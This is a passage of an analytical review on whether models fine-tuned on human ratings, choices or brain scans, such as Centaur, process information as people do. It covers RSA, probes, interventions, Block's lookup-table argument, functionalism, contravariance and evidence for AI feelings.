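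### What Knights measured

Knights did not report a similarity analysis of hidden states, a probe or an intervention. The evidence for a change inside the vision transformer is its attention map, which was also the training target. A more human-like map therefore shows that the training worked, but not how the model represents objects.

The penalty on changes to the final summary vector makes the claim of "genuine representational change" harder to support, because that vector is the only place where a new representation of an object could affect the model's answer. Knights also counts the ability to align attention "independently of feature representations" as a strength of the method. The two statements are compatible only if "representational change" means a change in attention.

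Attention can change considerably without affecting the summary vector. In a simplified layer, the summary gathers Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the vector for patch i and aᵢ is the share of attention it receives. If training changes each share by Δaᵢ, the gathered information changes by

Σ Δaᵢvᵢ

The changes in the shares add up to zero, so if all the affected patches have the same vector, this sum is zero too. For example, if two patches both have the vector (3, 1), splitting attention 70–30 or 30–70 between them gives the same result. Real patches rarely have identical vectors, but nearby patches may have similar ones, and in later layers their vectors already contain information from one another. Shifting attention among similar patches could bring the map closer to the human one while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

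The study therefore shows that attention routing changed, but not that the model represents objects differently. It doesn't rule that out either, because the penalty applied only to the final summary vector, so the vectors for individual patches could still change.

Several measurements could show more, each made on the base model, the tuned model and the shuffled control:

- RSA on the patch vectors for a set of objects, to see whether the tuned model's similarities are closer to people's judgements after correcting for similar pixels.
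- A probe that uses the summary vector to detect whether a photograph contains a particular small object. Higher accuracy in the tuned model would suggest that more information about small objects reaches the summary.
- An intervention on attention. In a photograph of a cup on a large sofa, a researcher could replace the tuned model's attention weights with the base model's and leave the rest of the tuned model unchanged.

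The intervention would be the most useful because it tests whether the tuned model relies on its new attention to small objects. If it does, it should give "cup" a lower probability after the replacement. If the probability stays the same across many such photographs, the map may look human-like without much affecting what the model recognises.

### Fine-tuning on ratings of the senses

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tests how far training on human ratings carries over to other ratings and tasks. People rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They trained one version on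 all eleven ratings for English words and another on only the six sensory ratings for Dutch words.

They then used RSA to compare the pattern of similarities between words in the models' ratings and in people's:

| Model | Correlation on English words | Correlation on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

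The improvement clearly carried over between languages. It also extended to actions that the Dutch version had not learned to rate. On the motor ratings alone, the Dutch version's ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with people's, compared with 0.11 for the base model. For hand actions, the correlation was 0.68, but the paper reports both 0.14 and 0.51 for the base model, so the size of the gain is unclear.

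A third version learned to answer multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, but this training carried over poorly to ratings. It was no better than the base model on five of the eleven kinds of rating, and its motor correlation was only 0.14. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the task matters, but the amount of training may matter too, since this version had 800 training examples, compared with 14,148 for the Dutch version and 25,938 for the English one.

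Wu and colleagues say that training on ratings reorganises the model's representations. Their main evidence is that the base model and the English-trained model rated different words most accurately. The rank correlation between the two models' accuracy across words was −0.05.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the mixture account. If the trained model's ratings T were a weighted average of the base model's ratings B and the human ratings P, its errors would be

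T − P = (1 − w)(B − P)

Every error would shrink by the same proportion, so the words would stay in the same order and the rank correlation would be 1. But a model that had learned to copy the ratings afresh and made new mistakes would probably also show a near-zero correlation.

The study also did not examine the models' hidden states. Its similarity analysis used the ratings the models produced, so it shows only that their answers were reorganised. The gains on motor ratings could come from relationships between sensory and motor ratings in the human data. For instance, things that people taste are often things they put in their mouths. A stricter test would use words whose sensory ratings poorly predict their motor ratings.

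### Moral judgements and brain scans

In 2024, researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on a benchmark of moral judgements, on brain scans of people making moral judgements, or on both. They then measured how closely the models' activations matched the scans. Larger models generally matched them better, but fine-tuning did not significantly improve the match.

The models were small even for the time, and brain scans are noisy, so the study might have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that training on human data, even brain data, doesn't necessarily make a model's hidden states more like brain activity.

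A general improvement in the match would also be hard to interpret, because training might make hidden states better predictors of activity throughout the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) tests a more specific prediction. It prompts or fine-tunes models to act as six kinds of expert, pairs each with a brain region, and compares this predicted pairing with all 720 ways of assigning the six experts to the six regions. If the predicted pairing gave the best match, the p-value would be 1/720, or about 0.001. The paper reports that the experts align better with the corresponding brain systems, a pattern that a general improvement would not produce.

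### Centaur's hidden states and brain activity

In the 2024 preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues claimed that fine-tuning on human choices had brought the model's hidden states closer to human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. Participants saw either the magic-carpet story or an abstract version, neither of which was in Psych-101.

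For each person and brain region, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict activity from each model's hidden states before each choice and after feedback. They fitted it to two blocks of the scanning session and tested it on a third. Centaur's hidden states predicted activity better than Llama's at every layer (p ≤ 0.001), with a peak correlation of about 0.37.

Centaur had never learned from brain scans, so it couldn't have copied this pattern directly. But it had learned to predict choices, and choices affect brain activity. Its predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants responded with their right hands. If a model got better at predicting which button someone would press, it could predict this activity better without working through the task as people do.

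The researchers could test this by first predicting brain activity from simpler variables, such as the person's choice, the probability Centaur gave that choice and the reward, and then adding the hidden states. If Centaur's advantage over Llama disappeared, its better predictions of choices would probably explain the result. If the advantage remained, particularly in regions that respond to surprising rewards, that would strengthen the case that Centaur has a more human-like representation.

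Binz and colleagues also compared the models with brain activity from five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Across all layers, Centaur's correlation with this activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's (p = 0.045), but the difference was not significant at any single layer. They acknowledge that the gain was marginal. The result suggests that fine-tuning on choices did not damage the match in an unrelated task, but it is little evidence of a general move towards human-like processing.

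Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested what such scores can reveal in general. They replaced the brain with artificial neural networks whose designs they knew, and checked whether standard comparisons could pick out the right design from six candidates, including a network of the same design trained from a different random start.

Regression usually scored the right design highest, but for several layers it scored a wrong one higher. For example, some layers of ResNet18, a network without recurrent connections, matched CORnet-S, a recurrent network, better than they matched another ResNet18. Someone who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the ResNet18 had recurrent connections. Centred kernel alignment, a measure closely related to RSA, always ranked the right design first, although some wrong designs scored almost as high.

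These conditions were favourable, since the right design was among the candidates and the artificial "recordings" contained no noise. With real recordings from monkeys, very different networks scored almost the same in three of the four visual areas that Han and colleagues examined. Centaur and Llama share the same architecture, so comparing them doesn't involve choosing between designs. But if a regression can lead researchers to identify a network without feedback loops as one with them, a higher score isn't enough to show that Centaur's steps have become more human.

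### The reply to Centaur

Da Pelo and colleagues set out to show that general-purpose models could match brain activity without training on Psych-101. They gave models instructions for the two-step task and an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions. At each decision, the models made a choice and wrote a predicted activity level for each region. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

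Da Pelo and colleagues say that these figures are not directly comparable with Centaur's 0.37, which is much lower but measures something else. Suppose the usual activity in three regions is 5, 3 and 1. The real values are 5.2, 3.1 and 0.9 on one trial and 4.8, 2.9 and 1.1 on the next. A model that outputs 5, 3 and 1 every time has a correlation of nearly 1 with the real values on both trials, because each region's activity stays close to its usual level. But the model does not predict how the trials differ, which the regression for Centaur had to do.

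Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have partly reproduced the example profile. Their experiment shows that a high correlation across regions is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of brain-like processing. It doesn't show that Centaur's result is as easy to achieve, and the comparison with Llama suggests that fine-tuning contributed to that result.

The researchers also tested how well general-purpose models fitted human choices in the two-step task. The models could look up a stored file about the task, and the researchers estimated the models' choice probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times. The p-values come from approximate tests against Centaur.

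| Model | Negative log-likelihood | p-value for the difference from Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | Not applicable |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 0.002 |

All five came closer to Centaur than the original Llama (0.63) or the specialised cognitive model (0.61) did. Only Llama 4 Maverick was not significantly worse than Centaur (p = 0.095), but that doesn't show that the two are equal.

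A bigger problem is that the stored file showed which options would pay off on the current trial, which participants could not know before choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the score rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, barely better than guessing. The close fit therefore depended heavily on information participants did not have, so it is poor evidence that models without Centaur's training can predict people equally well from what those people knew.

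Da Pelo and colleagues also argue from Centaur's architecture that it lacks the mechanism people use to plan in this task. People who plan combine the chance of reaching each planet with the value of what they expect to find there. Centaur has no separate component for these chances, but its hidden states could encode them. An intervention could test whether Centaur uses them.

Suppose one spaceship reaches the better planet 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.4, the first ship is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the second 0.52. If Centaur encodes the two probabilities, a researcher could find where and swap them. A model that plans should then prefer the second ship, while one that only repeats rewarded choices should not. Running the same test on Llama would show whether any planning came from training on the human choices in Psych-101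 or was already there.

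## Decide how much matching could ever show

Swapping two probabilities inside Centaur would test one step of one theory of how people plan. A sceptic could still deny that a model processes information as people do, no matter how many such tests it passed. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether any set of matches between a model and people could settle the question.

### A machine that looks up every answer

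In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine intended to show that matching behaviour is never enough. It holds a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so many strings of sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then uses the list as follows:

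1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

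Block imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. A model could likewise be intelligent without human-like processing.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Even if that is right about intelligence, it doesn't support the claim that a model has human-like processing, because that claim is about internal processes.

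### Why the table is impossible, and why that isn't enough

Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. He estimates that with 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

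That reply is fair for a definition, but someone studying a real model wants to know what that model might be doing, which depends on what can fit inside it. A table would be too big even for Ann and Ben's card game. Each round has four possible outcomes (either deck, and a win or a loss), so 100 rounds have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories. Centaur has 70 billion parameters, fewer than 10¹¹, so it can't hold a separate answer for each history. If it predicts people well after histories it has never seen, it must be using something much shorter than a table.

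A rule much shorter than a stored table may still be nothing like what people do. Ann's rule has only two entries (stay after a win, switch after a loss), but it covers histories of any length. So success on an unlimited supply of new cases rules out a stored table in practice, but the model could still be using a shortcut.

Block also suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. A language model could be a hybrid too, combining memorised answers, shortcuts and steps that resemble people's.

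Some defenders of the behavioural definition might add the condition that the system must answer sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it concedes his main point. Anyone who argues from Centaur's size concedes it too, because that argument rules out a table only by combining the model's behaviour with a fact about its insides.

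### From a good fit to a mechanism

In the ascription fallacy, as Da Pelo and colleagues describe it, someone first infers a human-like mechanism from a machine's human-level performance. They then explain the machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people.

For example, people tend to forget the middle of a list, which a psychologist might explain by the limits of human memory. A model trained on people's recall would tend to leave out the middle too. But if the whole list is in its prompt, available at every step, limited memory would not explain the model's mistakes, even if it does explain people's.

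Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning that they find in research comparing networks with people:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would explicitly accept the first premise, since very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They add that researchers don't apply the premise consistently. Some networks label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an imperceptible change to its pixels. These networks don't do what humans do, so by that premise they shouldn't correlate with human data. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs to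 be modified.

The reverse premise, that a model which does what humans do will fit human data, is much easier to defend. But under that premise, a good fit doesn't prove that the model does what humans do. For example, Ben wins 68% of his games, but an unidentified player with the same win rate may be Ann. In a talk abstract posted by the University of Basel (2021), Guest and Martin identify this mistaken inference as affirming the consequent.

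Their criticism is right about proof but less damaging to evidence, because most scientific evidence has this form, and they themselves say they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. If Ann and Ben are equally likely to get a score, the ratio is 1 and the score can't help tell them apart. But Ben often stays with a deck after a loss and Ann never does, so seeing this once rules Ann out.

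### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states. On this view, processing information like a human means having the same causal organisation as a human at some chosen level. If a model has states that correspond to the human ones, and those states affect one another and the model's behaviour in the same way, there is nothing further to find at that level, even though the brain is made of neurons and the model runs on a chip.

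Da Pelo and colleagues call Centaur's supporters functionalists by default, because those supporters mainly compare outputs. They accept that the version of functionalism they criticise is close to behaviourism, whereas functionalism as just described requires much more than matching outputs. Block's table would not meet that stricter requirement. Its only changing internal state is its place in the list of conversations, so it has no separate states to play the roles of a memory, a belief and a wish.

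Da Pelo and colleagues agree with careful functionalists that matching outputs is not enough, but the two sides could still disagree about how much of the internal processing has to match.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes two views from the philosophy of neuroscience on how closely a model must match a system to explain it. Both distinguish phenomenal models, which describe what a system does, from explanatory models, which identify the parts and organisation that produce that behaviour. Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed that an explanatory model must map onto the mechanism it explains. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins defend a looser version that allows for abstraction, so the model's internal structure need not be identical to the brain's.

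The looser version seems more reasonable, because every useful model leaves something out. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* notes that people who think deep networks explain vision can admit that the explanation is incomplete. Phenomenal models are also useful, for example for suggesting hypotheses, which is the only use Misra and Kim claim for their language models.

### Harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed

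Functionalists can also argue that if a model matches human behaviour on a hard enough task, its processing is likely to be organised the same way. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be.

In the card game, Ann and Ben both win 68% of the time when the decks stay the same. If the decks swap after every 20 cards, Ann does worse only on the first card after each swap and still wins about 66%. A player who held Ben's opinion and never revised it would win 50%. The harder game therefore separates two strategies that scored the same in the easier one, although other rules that track the swaps might also reach 66%.

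*Contravariance Theory* proves a version of the principle for certain neural networks. Suppose that in two adjacent layers, weighted sums of one network's activations reproduce the other's. This doesn't mean that their individual units match, since the same information could be spread across the units differently. But let d be the number of units in the earlier of the two layers, and let m be the smallest number of units whose nonlinear effects the task requires there. Under the theorem's assumptions,

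share of units that match one to one ≥ m/d

If a task requires 700 of the 1,000 units in a layer, at least 70% of the units are guaranteed to match, but the guarantee falls to 5% if the task requires only 50. Another theorem shows that, in networks without redundant units, a match at the final layer almost always implies a match at the earlier layers.

These results make convergence between models and brains more plausible, but they don't yet show that it has happened. *Contravariance Theory* leaves open whether brains lack redundancy in the required sense and whether training leads networks to the rare exceptions. The theorems also compare networks built from similar layers, so they can't rule out a system that works quite differently.

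Predicting choices in 160 experiments is harder than predicting them in one, so Centaur's breadth is some evidence of human-like processing. But a large network might have room for a different shortcut in each experiment. *Contravariance Theory* argues that large networks may still use most of their units, and suggests checking this by removing units or narrowing layers to see when performance drops.

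### Human-like in strategy but not in steps

Suppose people follow the learning rule from the card game, in which each result r (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) updates a deck's running value V:

new V = V + a(r − V)

If a is 0.5 and V starts at 0.5, a win raises V to 0.75, a loss then lowers it to 0.375, and another win raises it to 0.6875. The player can forget each result after updating V.

A language model that recalculates the value from its prompt before every choice could use a weighted average instead:

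V after n results = (1 − a)ⁿ · V₀ + Σ a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ · rᵢ

Here V₀ is the starting value and rᵢ is the i-th result. For the same three results, this gives 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6875. The two methods always agree, because applying the first formula n times gives the second.

The model uses a human-like strategy but carries it out in different steps. It values each deck by its past results, giving recent ones more weight, and so makes the same choices as people would. But a person keeps one number per deck and adjusts it, while the model keeps every result and recalculates the values from all of them each time, which takes more computation as the session goes on.

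If someone deleted the early rounds from the record, the person's estimate would stay the same, because it already reflects those rounds, but the model's would usually change. A psychologist can ignore this difference when predicting choices with the full record available, but not when studying how distraction or forgetting affects learning.

Something similar happens in real networks. *Contravariance Theory* cites work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. When these networks learned harder tasks from different random starts, their activity unfolded in more similar ways, but their weights differed more.

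Researchers therefore have to choose the level of description before they see the results. If a model's steps don't match people's and its developers then call its strategy human-like, they may be right, but that is a different claim, which they should test separately.

Scoring systems don't remove the need for this choice. Da Pelo and colleagues assess models with the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which combines three numbers between 0 and 1. G measures how many kinds of task a model covers, and M measures how well its accuracy, errors and timing match people's. The third number depends on S, the weighted share of a cognitive theory's mechanisms that the model contains. They turn S into a ratio, (1 − S)/(S + 0.01), then invert and rescale it. The algebra simplifies to (S + 0.01)/1.01, which is almost exactly S, so the overall score is roughly

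0.5S + 0.25G + 0.25M

Block argues that programmers could in principle extend his table to a robot with every human behavioural capacity. With suitable delays added, the robot would have S = 0 but could have G = 1 and M = 1, for a score of about 0.5. A model with all the right mechanisms and no points for anything else would score the same. Da Pelo and colleagues say that good performance should not make up for missing mechanisms, but a weighted sum allows that. Reporting S separately would be safer, though S would still depend on which theory the researchers choose and how finely they divide it into mechanisms.

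### Judging whether AI systems feel

Researchers who ask whether AI systems have feelings face a similar problem. Studies of animals look for behavioural markers of pain, such as guarding an injury or giving up something valuable to avoid a shock. If a crab abandons a good shelter to escape shocks, it can't be imitating descriptions of human behaviour, because it has never read any.

Language models learn from text in which people describe pain, beg for it to stop and make sacrifices to avoid it. A model could therefore produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Philosophers call this the gaming problem, although the model need not be trying to deceive anyone.

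In Block's example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Both grandmasters face brilliant play, but it isn't evidence of Jones's intelligence, because he only echoes theirs. A chatbot's plea for mercy may likewise echo the people who wrote its training text.

The gaming problem weakens the evidence that a system has feelings, but it isn't evidence that the system has none. Block recalls Hilary Putnam's imaginary community of people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and also imagines people who feel no pain but pretend perfectly. A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is unreliable for the same reason as its pleas, especially if its developers trained it to give that denial.

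Reports of pain can be true even when the speaker learned the words from other people, since children learn them this way and nobody doubts that they feel pain. But the evidence for children's pain doesn't come only from what they say. Babies cry before they can talk, and their nervous systems are like those of the adults around them. We have neither kind of evidence for a language model.

Developers could try to rule out copying by training a model on text that never mentions feelings and testing whether it describes anything like them. This resembles removing the object-size bias from Knights's training maps. If the filtering worked, an unprompted description of something like pain would be much harder to explain as copying.

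The filtering would be very difficult, though. Descriptions of feelings appear throughout fiction, medical notes and jokes, and removing every mention of "pain" would still leave sentences such as "she winced". A filter strict enough to work might also leave the model without the concepts it would need to report a feeling, so the absence of such reports would be weak evidence that it had no feelings. The result also might not apply to models trained in the ordinary way.

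Researchers could also look inside a model for a state that plays the role of pain, for example by disrupting other activities, driving avoidance and affecting later learning. They could then alter the state and check whether these effects change. For a functionalist, such changes could be strong evidence of feeling. But some philosophers doubt that causal organisation is enough for feeling. Block describes a system that looks and acts like a person but is run by a crowd of tiny people who imitate the causal organisation of a human mind. If such a system would feel nothing, a model could match that organisation completely without feeling anything either.

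A claim about processing at a stated level is only a claim that the model's steps at that level correspond to those in human processing, so enough evidence of the right kind could establish it. A claim about feeling also depends on whether functionalism is true, which no test of a model can settle.

### The least evidence for each claim

The table returns to the three claims about processing from the start. Each row assumes the evidence in the rows above it.

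| Claim | Least evidence that would warrant it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces human statistics on inputs like those it was trained on | A close fit to new people or items that played no part in training or in choosing the model, better than the base model's and stable across repeated training runs | The fit disappears on new items, or a fixed average human answer fits just as well |
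| The model has learned a rule that produces human patterns in new conditions | Matches with new human data in several conditions chosen beforehand, including some where copying the training data predicts a different answer, and a clear advantage over models trained on shuffled targets | People's behaviour changes with the conditions and the model's does not |
| The model reaches human answers by the human process, at a stated level | A human theory that specifies the steps at that level, matches on process features left out of training, and interventions on the model's internal states that change its behaviour as the theory predicts | The model contains the right information but doesn't use it, or a rival process at the same level predicts the results equally well |
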